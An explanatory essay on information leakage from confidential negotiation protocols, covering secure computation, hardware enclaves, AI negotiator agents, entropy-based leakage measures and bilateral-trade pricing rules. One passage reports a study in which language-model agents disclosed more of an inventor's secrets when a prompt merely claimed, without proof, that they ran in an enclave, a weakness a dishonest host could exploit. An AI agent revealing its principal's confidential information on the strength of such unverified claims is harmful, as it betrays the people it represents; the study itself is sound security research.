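# What a Concluded or Failed Deal Reveals About Negotiators' Secret Limits

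## What a confidential negotiation protocol keeps secret

A confidential negotiation protocol lets two parties find out whether they can agree, and on what terms, without showing each other the private figures they bargain from. Each party gives its figures to something it trusts more than it trusts the other side, which may be a human mediator, a cryptographic program that the two run together, or a sealed computer. Both then learn the result. The theory dates from the early 1980s, when economists modelled bargaining between parties with private valuations and the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two people could learn which of them was richer without disclosing their wealth. Since 2025, researchers have also proposed putting AI agents inside the sealed computer to do the bargaining.

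The protocol hides the figures, but the result depends on them. A seller who learns that the buyer has agreed to pay 80 knows that the buyer was willing to pay at least 80, however good the cryptography. Even a secure protocol leaves open how much the result reveals and how that could be reduced.

### Limits and viable deals

The most important figure is a party's limit, the worst price it would accept, which economists call its reservation value. This is the seller's minimum or the buyer's maximum. A deal is viable when the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, because there is then a price both could accept. If the buyer would pay up to 90 and the seller would take 60, any price from 60 to 90 leaves both at least as well off as walking away. If the buyer would pay only up to 60 and the seller would take no less than 90, no price is acceptable to both.

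*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses this set-up to test AI negotiators. Neither side observes the other's limit, so each has to infer from the offers whether a viable deal exists and how wide the range of acceptable prices is. Each side also has an incentive to hide its limit. A buyer who knew that the seller would go down to 60 would have little reason to offer more, and the seller would lose nearly all of the 30 units of gain that the deal creates. So each side bluffs, and sometimes a viable deal fails because both bluffed too hard.

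### The imaginary mediator

Suppose instead that the two negotiators both completely trust a mediator. Each privately tells the mediator their limit. The mediator applies a rule they agreed on beforehand, announces the outcome and reveals nothing else. The rule might be to say only whether a deal is viable, or to name a price as well.

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with this mediator. Ran Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* says that attempts to define a secure protocol share the idea that running it should be "just as good" as handing all the inputs to a trusted party who computes the answer and gives each participant its share. By this definition, a protocol is secure if nobody learns more from it than they would have learned from the mediator. The usual proof shows that a participant who knew only its own input and the outcome could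 have produced a convincing imitation of every message it received, so it learns nothing more from the messages.

Secure computation, a form of cryptography, meets this standard without a mediator. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical method for two parties, garbled circuits. The method carries over easily to a sale. The buyer and seller write their rule ("is the buyer's number at least the seller's?") as a circuit of simple logic gates. The seller encrypts the table of possible results for each gate, along with its own input, and sends both to the buyer. The buyer gets the keys that match its own input through oblivious transfer, in which the seller supplies keys without learning which ones the buyer took. The buyer then works through the circuit gate by gate to reach an encrypted answer, and the seller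 provides the key to that answer only. This basic version assumes that both sides follow the instructions, but stronger versions also protect against a party that cheats.

To be as secure as a mediator who hears each party in private, a protocol must prevent more than eavesdropping. With some encryption schemes, a person who holds an encrypted bid of 100 can turn it into a valid encrypted bid of 101 without learning either number. Nobody could do this with the mediator, so a secure protocol must prevent it too. A dishonest party can still submit a false limit. Neither the mediator nor any protocol that only processes the numbers it receives can check that 60 is really the seller's minimum. An outcome is therefore evidence about the number a party submitted, and about its true limit only to the extent that the party was honest.

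Secure computation was mostly theory until January 2008, when Danish farmers used it to trade sugar beet contracts. As ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* explains, several thousand farmers held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, and the contracts needed to move to the farms where growing beets paid best. The organisers held a double auction, in which many buyers and sellers bid at once and all trade takes place at the single price that best balances supply and demand. A bid shows roughly what growing beets is worth to a farm, which a farmer has good reason to keep from Danisco. According to Copenhagen Business School's 2008 announcement, *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation*, three networked PCs computed the price from some 2,400 bids without decrypting them. The price was 199 kroner, at which farmers wanted to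 buy 2,349 tons and sell about 2,057, the closest the bids came to balancing. Bogetoft and Nielsen's *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* lists negotiations among the other possible uses of the technology.

At the end, the PCs decrypted the price and the list of buyers and sellers. Anyone who saw both could conclude that each farmer who bought had been willing to pay at least 199 kroner, and that each farmer who sold had been willing to accept 199 or less. This information was contained in the outcome itself, so the cryptography had not failed.

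### The inference that cryptography permits

The definition of security deliberately allows such conclusions. Each party may deduce whatever follows from the outcome and its own input, which cryptographers call the acceptable information flow. Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) object in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* that the literature has therefore largely ignored this flow, and that it is not always acceptable, for instance when insurers and hospitals pool medical records.

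A better protocol would not stop the buyer from narrowing down the seller's limit. Write the rule as a function f, the seller's limit as s, the buyer's limit as b and the outcome as z, so that z = f(s, b). The buyer knows b and z, so it can rule out every value of s for which the rule would have produced a different outcome. The remaining values are the ones the seller might still have. The buyer doesn't need to intercept a message or break a key to do this, and it could do the same after a meeting with the mediator. Any correct protocol for f must deliver z, so it gives the buyer all the information it needs. To change which values remain, the parties have to compute a different function, one whose outcome is vaguer or partly random, and accept that it will sometimes serve them less well.

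How much a party learns about the other's secret can depend heavily on its own input. *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) examines a rule with two yes-or-no inputs that returns "yes" only if both inputs are "yes". Suppose two firms use this rule to answer in secret whether they would merge on terms already on the table. A firm that answers yes will learn the other's answer for certain, whatever the result. A firm that answers no learns nothing, because it already knew the result would be "no merger". The protocol and its proof of security are the same in both cases. The paper calls this effect functionality-inherent leakage, and its software takes a description of a rule and searches for the inputs that would reveal the most.

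Some loss of secrecy is unavoidable in any negotiation. If a rule's announcement never varied with the seller's limit, it would reveal nothing about that limit, but the parties could not use it to learn whether they have a viable deal.

### Enclaves and AI negotiators

Secure computation needs more computing resources as the rule grows more complicated, and nobody knows how to write a free-ranging discussion of something like an unpatented invention as a circuit of manageable size. Another way to provide the same secrecy is an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme in which an inventor and an investor each brief an AI agent, and the two agents bargain inside the enclave. The investor's agent has a spending cap. Only an agreed deal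 comes out; if the talks fail, the enclave deletes the session. The paper states that if the environment is fully secure, no player learns more about another's private input than the final outputs reveal. This is the same guarantee that the mediator provides, and it allows the same inferences from the outcome.

Parties who use garbled circuits have to trust that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, while parties who use an enclave have to trust a manufacturer's chip. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that researchers had defeated current Intel and AMD designs with a circuit board costing under $200, though the attack required control of the server's software and brief physical access. Stephenson and colleagues anticipate breaches and suggest splitting a secret among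 enclaves from different providers, so that several would have to collude to learn it. They also derive how valuable a secret can be before collusion becomes profitable. The parties must also trust the program inside the enclave, which they can check through attestation, a hardware-generated proof that the enclave is running the program they expect. Finally, they must trust the AI model to apply the rule accurately and retain nothing. Shumailov and colleagues concede that the assurance of this is heuristic and weaker than a cryptographic proof.

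The agents are another weak point, because an AI model cannot observe the machine it runs on and has to rely on the text it is given. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected setting and 0.45 when it claimed, without proof, that the agent was in an enclave. Adding a passing attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and three models disclosed less than they had with the claim alone. A failing attestation cut the average to 0.09. The enclaves and attestations were simulated, but the unsupported claim increased disclosure more than the passing attestation did, which a dishonest host could exploit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for individual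 users, found that reaching agreement does not show that the agent represented its user faithfully.

### A buyer, a seller and 128 possible limits

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much an outcome reveals. A buyer and a seller each have a limit that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 128. The two limits are independent, and both parties and any observer know all this. Unless stated otherwise, the buyer and seller submit their true limits.

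Each party's limit has 128, or 2⁷, possible values, so finding it takes seven yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. Each answer is worth one bit, so each party starts with a 7-bit secret. The buyer's limit is at least the seller's in 8,256 of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible pairs. A viable deal therefore exists slightly more than half the time, and the excess over half comes from ties, which count as viable.

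Suppose a buyer's limit is 90 and the rule is to announce only whether a deal is viable. If the announcement is yes, the seller's limit is between 1 and 90, so the buyer can rule out 38 of the 128 candidates. If it is no, the seller's limit is between 91 and 128, so only 38 candidates remain. Like the firm that answered no to the merger, a buyer whose limit is 128 would learn nothing, because the announcement would be yes whatever the seller's limit was.

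In a real house sale, both sides look at the same recent sales on the same street, so their limits tend to move together and each can guess much of the other's before negotiations begin. Each therefore starts with fewer than 7 bits left to learn about the other's limit. The example assumes independent limits so that the buyer can infer nothing about the seller's limit from its own, and anything it learns must come from the outcome.

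### Who may be watching

The other party to the negotiation, called the counterpart, can usually infer more than any other observer because it can combine the outcome with its own limit, which it knows exactly. If a deal is announced as viable, a buyer with a limit of 90 can rule out every seller's limit above 90. An outsider, who sees only the announcement, can't rule out any seller's limit. Even 128 is possible if the buyer's limit is also 128, though high seller's limits have become much less likely. The mediator is not counted as an observer because secure computation doesn't use one. With an enclave, the machine's operator is prevented from observing the limits only as long as the hardware remains secure.

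A later trading partner, such as the next buyer to approach the same seller or the old counterpart back for another round, may see no more than the outsider does but has a use for the information. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) cites a lawsuit in which Texas and other states alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids in its advertising auctions to set personalised minimum prices for the same advertisers later. Google ran those auctions and so held the bids themselves, which a secure protocol would have kept from it, but a trading partner who can only infer a limit from outcomes has the same motive. The inference does more harm the longer the limit stays current. Someone who has sold their only house has little left to protect, while a manufacturer that sells the same component every month will probably bring much the same limit to its next negotiation.

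## How to measure what an outcome gives away

A buyer with a limit of 90 who hears that a deal is viable can cross off every seller's limit above 90. Counting the limits that remain is enough here, because they all began equally likely and the rule leaves nothing to chance. The general method is Bayes' rule, which has three steps:

1. The observer lists the limits the other party might have and gives each a probability, taking account of anything its own limit suggests.
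2. When the outcome arrives, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance that this limit would have produced this outcome, given the observer's own input. If the rule is fixed and the observer knows its own input, that chance is either 1 or 0, so some limits drop out and the others stay.
3. The observer scales up what is left so that the probabilities again add to 1.

After a yes, the buyer with a limit of 90 should raise the probability of each of the seller's 90 remaining possible limits from 1/128 to 1/90. An outsider can't rule out any limit but can still update their probabilities. If the seller's limit were 1, there would have been a yes whatever the buyer's limit was, but if it were 128, there would have been a yes only 1 time in 128. The outsider should therefore think a seller's limit of 1 is 128 times as likely as a limit of 128.

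The method's results depend on how accurate the starting probabilities are. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider point out that an observer's assumptions may be wrong, and they measure how accurate the observer's beliefs become instead of how certain. A buyer who starts from a false rumour can become more certain about the seller's limit without estimating it any better. In the running example everyone knows the true distribution, so this problem doesn't arise.

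### Three measures of leakage

Leakage is the observer's uncertainty before the outcome minus its uncertainty afterwards. Quantitative information flow, the field that studies leakage, has several definitions of uncertainty, and they can give different results.

The most common measure is Shannon entropy. If the possible limits have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer using the best strategy would need to find the limit. For 128 equally likely limits, it is 7 bits. The leakage is then 7 bits minus the average entropy left after the outcome is known, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

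Suppose the buyer submits 64 and the rule announces only whether a deal is viable. Half the time it is, and the seller's limit is between 1 and 64. Otherwise the limit is between 65 and 128. Either way, 64 of the 128 possible limits remain, so the buyer's uncertainty falls from 7 bits to 6 and the buyer learns exactly 1 bit.

Now suppose the buyer submits 8. The answer is yes 1 time in 16, which leaves 8 candidates, or 3 bits of uncertainty. The other 15 times it is no, which leaves 120 candidates, or 6.91 bits. The average is 6.66 bits. The buyer learns only 0.34 bits because the answer is usually the no it expected.

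Min-entropy measures the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, defines it as log₂(1/V), where V is the probability that the observer's best guess is correct. Before the negotiation, V is 1/128 and the min-entropy is 7 bits, the same as the Shannon entropy. To find the min-entropy that remains afterwards, Smith averages V over the outcomes and converts the average to bits.

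By this measure, the buyer who submits 8 learns a full bit. The buyer can prepare one guess for each answer, say 5 for a yes and 100 for a no, and will be right if the seller's limit is either number. Two of the 128 possible limits now lead to a correct guess instead of one, so the chance of guessing correctly has doubled. The same holds if the buyer submits 64 or any other number from 1 to 127, because each answer allows one prepared guess wherever the dividing line falls. Shannon entropy gives a yes to 8 little weight because it is rare, while min-entropy gives it as much weight as a no. The yes is 15 times less likely than the no, but the guess that follows it is 15 times more likely to be right.

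Min-entropy suits a password, where a near miss is worthless, but a negotiator who guesses 61 when the other side's limit is 60 has learned nearly everything it wanted. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, account for near misses with a gain function, which assigns a reward to each guess for each possible secret. The observer picks the guess with the highest expected reward, and the leakage is log₂ of the factor by which seeing the outcome raises that expected reward. Min-entropy is the special case where the reward is 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise.

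Suppose any guess within 10 of the seller's limit earns 1. The best guess at the start covers 21 of the 128 limits. A buyer who submits 64 can cover 21 limits after either answer, or 42 in all, so the buyer learns 1 bit. A buyer who submits 8 can cover all 8 remaining limits after a yes and 21 after a no, or 29 in all, so the buyer learns 0.47 bits.

When the reward is money, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the difference between the rewards before and after learning the outcome is often more meaningful than their ratio. Suppose the buyer returns for another unit, now worth 128 to it, and makes a single offer, which the seller accepts if it meets the seller's limit. With no information, the best offer is 64, which succeeds half the time and earns 32 on average. If the buyer had earlier submitted 64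 and heard yes, it can offer 64 again, knowing the seller will accept, and earn 64. If it had heard no, its best offer is 96, which earns 16 on average. The first negotiation therefore raises the buyer's expected profit on the second unit from 32 to 40.

| Buyer submits | Chance of a yes | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Leakage if a guess within 10 counts (bits) | Extra expected profit on the later offer |
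|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.47 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 in 128 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

When the secret is a limit, Shannon entropy ranks these submissions in the same order as profit does, but min-entropy doesn't distinguish between them. So Shannon entropy is the better default for bargaining, although only the profit column shows what the leak would cost the seller.

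### Why a yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit

An outcome with m possible values leaks at most log₂(m) bits on average, regardless of the rule or what the observer submits. The outcomes in the table have two possible values, so their leakage figures cannot exceed 1 bit.

Measured by Shannon entropy, with the observer's input fixed, the outcome Z leaks H(S) − H(S|Z) bits about the secret limit S, where H(S|Z) is the average entropy that remains once Z is known. This quantity is symmetric in S and Z, so it also equals H(Z) − H(Z|S). Since H(Z|S) can't be negative, the leakage is at most H(Z). If the m outcomes have probabilities q₁ to qₘ, then H(Z) is the average of log₂(1/q). The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/q is the sum of q × (1/q), which is m. So H(Z) is at most log₂(m), and it equals log₂(m)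 when all m outcomes are equally likely.

The proof also makes the leakage easier to calculate. Under a fixed rule, S determines Z, so H(Z|S) is zero and the leakage equals the entropy of the outcome. If a buyer submits 8, the answer is yes with probability 1/16, so the entropy, and therefore the leakage, is 0.34 bits.

A different argument covers min-entropy and every gain function whose rewards are never negative. Let V be the observer's best expected reward before seeing the outcome. The observer's guess for any one outcome adds no more to the expected reward than the same guess would earn over all cases, which is at most V. The total over all m outcomes is therefore at most m × V, so seeing the outcome multiplies the expected reward by at most m. Boreale (2014), in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, states this bound for min-entropy, and Smith proves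 that the leakage is exactly log₂(m) when the rule is fixed and all secrets are equally likely.

A deal-or-no-deal answer has two possible values, so it can leak at most 1 bit. An outcome that is either "no deal" or one of 128 prices has 129 possible values, so it can leak at most 7.01 bits. The seller's limit contains only 7 bits, so this second bound doesn't rule out the outcome revealing the limit completely.

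### Rare outcomes that reveal much more

The bound applies to the average over outcomes, and a single outcome can exceed it. If the buyer submits 8 and hears yes, its uncertainty about the seller's limit falls from 7 bits to 3. If it submits 1 and hears yes, it knows the limit exactly, although submitting 1 leaks only 0.07 bits on average.

Smith constructs a more extreme case. One program takes a 64-bit secret and publishes it in full if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. Another always publishes the last 9 bits. The first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it correctly. Shannon leakage is nonetheless slightly lower for the first program, at 8.2 bits compared with 9 for the second. Min-entropy leakage reflects the first program's greater risk, at about 61 bits.

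Even min-entropy averages over outcomes. Galois' *Measuring the Privacy of Computations* describes a test of a software tool on a secure sum of ten numbers, each from 0 to 4. The tool calculated that the sum would leak an expected 5.36 of the 23.2 bits of information in the ten numbers. The sum has 41 possible values, and 5.36 is log₂(41), as Smith's theorem requires. But a sum of 8 leaked 8.79 bits, and a sum of 0 would reveal all ten numbers, because each would have to be 0.

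A party deciding whether to take part should therefore look at the worst outcome as well as the average. Measuring the leakage from a single outcome is difficult, however, because subtracting entropies can give a negative number even when a party has learned something. Suppose a buyer thinks the seller's limit is 60 with probability 7/8, and 70 or 80 with probability 1/16 each. It submits 65 and is refused. The buyer now knows the limit is not 60, but the Shannon entropy of its beliefs has risen from 0.67 bits to 1, so subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of −0.33 bits. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss an example with the same probabilities and propose scoring the old and new beliefs against the same updated distribution. By that test, the old best guess, 60, has no chance of being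 right and the new one has an even chance, so the buyer has gained.

### Average salaries and the protection of a crowd

*Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2024) is the most detailed study of leakage from a real use of secure computation. It examines surveys of the gender pay gap in the Boston area, which used secure computation from 2015 to 2017 to find average salaries. The surveys' designers recommended at least five contributors. To calculate how much such an average reveals, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou divided the contributors into a target, an attacker and "spectators", who are neither, and compared the entropy of the target's salary before and after the attacker saw the result.

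An attacker who knows the average and the number of contributors can calculate the total and subtract the salary it entered. This leaves the sum of the target's and spectators' salaries, so the attacker learns the same amount whatever figure it enters. If there are no spectators, it learns the target's salary exactly.

The loss is small when there are spectators. Baccarini and colleagues modelled salaries with a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that fits most pay data, using parameters from real salaries. The target lost less than 5% of its entropy with five spectators and about 1% with 24. With four or more spectators, the shape of the distribution hardly affected the number of bits lost. For normally distributed inputs, they proved that t targets facing n spectators lose ½ log₂(1 + t/n) bits in total, however widely the salaries vary. One target therefore loses 0.5 bits with one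 spectator and 0.13 with five. The percentages depend on the distribution, because the same loss in bits is a smaller share of a more uncertain salary's entropy. When each input had 5.5 bits of entropy instead of about 3, three spectators were enough to limit the loss to 5%, and 13 were enough to limit it to 1%.

*On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) reports similar figures for an observer who contributes no input and sees only the sum of evenly distributed numbers. The sum leaks 0.721 bits about any one input when there are two inputs, 0.163 when there are five and 0.015 when there are 50. The leakage falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, but widening the range of possible inputs doesn't eliminate it.

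Baccarini and colleagues concede that Shannon entropy counts all bits equally, although the leading digit of a salary matters far more than the last. They reply that even the worst case they examined leaked only about 0.7 bits, which is less than one bit, whichever bit it is. That answers the objection for the average loss, but some people are more exposed than others. In their calculations with evenly distributed inputs, people whose inputs were near either end of the range had less protection than those in the middle, because few combinations of inputs produce an extreme total.

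The Boston survey ran more than once, so the study also examined two averages taken before anyone's salary had changed. The extra loss depended on how many spectators took part both times. With ten spectators in each run and half of them returning, the second run added 31% to the first run's loss, whether or not the target returned. When 60% returned, a target who took part only once lost an extra 52%, against 24% for one who took part twice. When 40% returned, a target who took part once lost an extra 18%, against 40% for one who took part twice. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the salaries of those who stayed, which exposes those who left. If the target's departure is the only change, the difference is the target's exact salary. Allowing for overlaps between 40% and 60%, the organisers would need seven spectators instead of five to keep the loss under 5%, and 33 instead of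 24 to keep it under 1%.

### Bargaining without a crowd

In a sale between two parties, only the buyer and seller see the outcome, and each already knows their own limit. If a protocol announced the average of the two limits, each party could double it and subtract their own limit to get the other's exactly. An outsider who saw the same average would learn only about 0.72 bits about either limit, because they wouldn't know the other one. Two negotiators also can't reduce the leakage by recruiting more participants, as the organisers of a salary survey can.

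Ah-Fat and Huth (2020), in *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions*, study auctions of goods that the seller can copy at almost no cost. Each buyer privately bids the most it would pay, and a secure computation sets the price. The paper derives formulas for the min-entropy that each bid retains once the price is known, so the parties can calculate the leakage without listing every combination of bids.

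The finding that an attacker's own input doesn't affect how much it learns holds for sums and averages, but not for a test of whether a deal is viable. Measured by Shannon entropy, the buyer who submits 64 learns three times as much as the one who submits 8, so a buyer willing to misstate its limit can choose how much to learn. The rule therefore has to protect the seller, by limiting the number of possible outcomes or, as Ah-Fat and Huth propose in their earlier work, by computing a deliberately altered function. With only two possible outcomes, the seller gives away at most 1 bit on average per negotiation, but a buyer who negotiates again with a different number can learn up to another bit each time.

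## What the agreed price and terms reveal

Two parties who learn that a deal is possible still need a price. Announcing it can reveal far more about their limits than the single bit in a yes-or-no answer, and how much more depends on the pricing rule.

### Midpoints, posted prices and single offers

The midpoint rule sets the price halfway between the two submitted limits, so the parties share the gain equally. Suppose a buyer submits 90 and the protocol announces a sale at 70. As with any announced average, each side can recover the other's number exactly. The buyer computes 2 × 70 − 90 = 50, and the seller computes 2 × 70 − 50 = 90. Each has learned all 7 bits of the other's limit. The buyer would have learned less from a failed negotiation, so a buyer who submits 90 learns 5.4 bits on average.

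Moving the price away from the midpoint of the two sides' numbers doesn't hide either number unless the price moves all the way to one of them. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, study rules that set the price at k times the buyer's number plus (1 − k) times the seller's. If k is strictly between 0 and 1 and both sides know it, each can work out the other's number from the price. If k is 1, the price is the buyer's number, so the seller learns it exactly, while the buyer learns only that the seller's number was no higher.

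A coarser price reveals less. If the protocol rounded the midpoint down to a multiple of 10, a buyer who submitted 90 and paid 70 would know only that the seller's limit was between 50 and 69, a loss of 2.7 bits. But some deals where the two limits are close would fail. For example, a buyer at 78 and a seller at 72 have no multiple of 10 between them.

A posted price doesn't depend on the parties' numbers. Suppose a mediator chooses 70 before hearing from either side, and both accept. The buyer pays the same 70 as before, but learns only that the seller's limit is at most 70. That rules out 58 of the 128 candidates and leaks 0.87 bits. The seller learns that the buyer's limit is at least 70, which leaks 1.12 bits. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral Trade*, point out that even a completed sale at a posted price gives no direct way to infer the gap between the two limits,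 and therefore the deal's value.

An outsider who sees a midpoint price of 70 is in a similar position to these two. Any of the 59 pairs of limits that average 70 would have produced that price, with the seller's limit anywhere from 12 to 70. Outsiders can learn more by combining the published prices of many deals.

Often one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. Suppose both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller with limit s who asks for p makes a profit of p − s if the buyer accepts, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected profit, (p − s)(1 − p), is highest when p = (1 + s)/2. A seller with a limit of 0.4 therefore asks for 0.7, and a buyer who follows the same reasoning can double the ask and subtract 1 to recover the 0.4. The buyer reveals much less, because its answer shows only whether its limit is above or below the ask. If the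 buyer makes the offer instead, its best bid is half its own limit, so the seller can double the bid to find that limit.

A buyer can infer a seller's limit from the ask only if different limits lead to different asks. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers who don't know how buyers' values are distributed and rely on a sample of them. The ask that would have earned the most on the sample is always one of the sampled values, since a seller asking for anything in between could go up to the next value without losing a customer. A seller with a sample of ten therefore has at most ten possible asks, and even a buyer who had seen the same sample would learn at most 3.3 bits about the seller's limit from the ask, on average.

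### Bids that hide the true limit

Few careful negotiators would report their true limit under a midpoint rule. If the sale still goes through, a buyer who understated its limit pays less, and a seller who overstated its limit receives more. The counterpart can then work out only the misstated limit from the price.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) describes an equilibrium between rational parties when both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A buyer with limit v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with limit c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. Neither can do better while the other keeps to its formula.

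The seller's asks are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it wins a few more sales, each worth v − b to it. But it also pays half the increase on every sale it would have made anyway, and the chance of such a sale is proportional to b − 1/4. The buyer should stop raising its bid when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives the buyer's formula, b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

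For example, a buyer with a limit of 0.8 might bid 0.617 and pay 0.5. The buyer doubles the price and subtracts its bid to get the seller's ask, 0.383. It then reverses the seller's formula by subtracting 1/4 and multiplying by 3/2, which gives the seller's true limit, 0.2, even though the seller overstated it by 0.18.

The same method works on any strategy that turns each limit into a different number, provided the counterpart knows the strategy. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives a more general argument using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an equivalent rule under which both parties report their true limits and the rule includes the shading. Here, that rule is to sell only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 0.5)/3. We can therefore measure the leakage by treating the reports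 as honest and applying this rule.

In practice, the counterpart may not know the strategy. Satterthwaite and Williams proved that the same game can have many equilibria, and some reveal far less than others. Suppose every seller with a limit up to 0.5 asks for 0.5, and the rest ask for 1. Every buyer with a limit of at least 0.5 bids 0.5, and the rest bid 0. Nobody gains by deviating. A buyer who bids more than 0.5, for example, only pays more. The midpoint rule then works like a posted price of 0.5, and a sale reveals one bit about each side, namely that the seller's limit is at most 0.5 and the buyer's is at least 0.5.

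Some evidence suggests that people play the more revealing equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which individual buyers' and sellers' bids over 50 rounds fit Chatterjee and Samuelson's formulas well. Bids still deviate from the formulas, and reversing a formula to estimate someone's limit from their bid magnifies the error by half. If a seller's ask is 0.02 away from the formula, the buyer's estimate of the seller's limit will be off by 0.03.

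### Lost deals

Shading destroys some viable deals. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium, a buyer at 0.6 and a seller at 0.4 fail to trade because the gap between them is less than 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can avoid such losses entirely. Their theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. No rule can then do all of the following without a subsidy from outside:

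- complete every viable deal;
- make honesty each party's best reply to an honest counterpart;
- ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part.

When limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and no one subsidizes the negotiation, the average gap between the limits in completed deals must be at least 1/2. If every viable deal went through, the average gap would be only 1/3. Completing all of those deals would take a subsidy of at least 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as the parties could expect to gain from trading. Without a subsidy, the best rule completes only the deals with a gap of at least 1/4, as the linear equilibrium does. So when two parties submit their true limits to a midpoint rule, they must have some reason to be honest other than the price.

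A rule can ensure that neither party gains by lying if it bases each party's price only on the other's stated limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a profit-seeking broker who does this. The buyer pays the seller's limit plus 1/2, the seller receives the buyer's limit minus 1/2, and they trade only if both are willing. If the buyer's limit is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.7, the seller receives 0.3, and the broker keeps the remaining 0.4. The buyer can then find the seller's limit by subtracting 1/2 from the price it paid, and the seller can find the buyer's by adding 1/2 to the price it received.

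Without a broker, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. If the price depended on the number the buyer submits, the buyer could lie to lower it, and if it depended on the seller's number, the seller could lie to raise it. To give neither of them a reason to lie, whatever the other does, the price can't depend on either number, so it must be a posted price. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only rules under which each trader has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other trader does. Because a posted price ignores what the parties submit, it also reveals little about their limits.

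A rule that makes honesty the best strategy can still reveal a party's limit, however. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, extended the result by proving that every rule with these properties gives both parties the same payoffs as a posted price drawn at random. In one of their examples, the price is the midpoint between the limits, but the sale goes ahead only with a probability equal to the gap between them. With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the parties trade at 0.5 with probability 0.6. A posted price drawn evenly from 0 to 1 would also fall between their limits with probability 0.6, and would average 0.5 when it did. Each party therefore expects the same profit under either rule, and honesty is the best strategy under both. But after a midpoint sale at 0.5, the buyer can work out from its own limit of 0.8 that the seller's is 0.2. After a sale at a posted price of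 0.5, the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is at most 0.5.

The table compares the rules when both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Viable deals completed | Possible gain achieved | What a sale tells the buyer about the seller's limit | What a sale tells the seller about the buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, honest limits | 100% | 100% | Exact value | Exact value |
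| Midpoint, linear equilibrium | 56% | 84% | Exact value | Exact value |
| Seller's single offer | 50% | 75% | Exact value | At least the ask |
| Posted price of 0.5 | 50% | 75% | At most 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Random posted price | 33% | 50% | At most the price | At least the price |

A well-chosen posted price completes as many deals as the seller's single offer and produces the same total gain, but it splits that gain equally, whereas the single offer gives the seller two-thirds. The linear equilibrium raises the total gain from 75% to 84% of what is possible, which on the scale of 1 to 128 adds about 2 units per negotiation to the two parties' combined gain. In the earlier example of a buyer who returned for another unit worth 128, knowing the seller's limit exactly would raise the buyer's expected profit from 32 to 63.5, so a seller who expects the same buyer back may well prefer the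 posted price.

This example favours posted prices because 0.5 is an obvious choice. Deng and colleagues summarise what researchers have proved for other distributions. A posted price can secure at least half the possible gain if the buyer's median limit is at least as high as the seller's, but in general it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction. A single offer from the right side guarantees at least 1/3.15 of the possible gain, or about 32%. No rule can guarantee more than about 74%.

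When limits can take only a few values, a posted price may lose no viable deals. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and every viable deal goes through at a posted price of 2. A sale then reveals both limits completely, since only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 would have agreed. This is just one bit of information about each party, because each limit had only two possible values.

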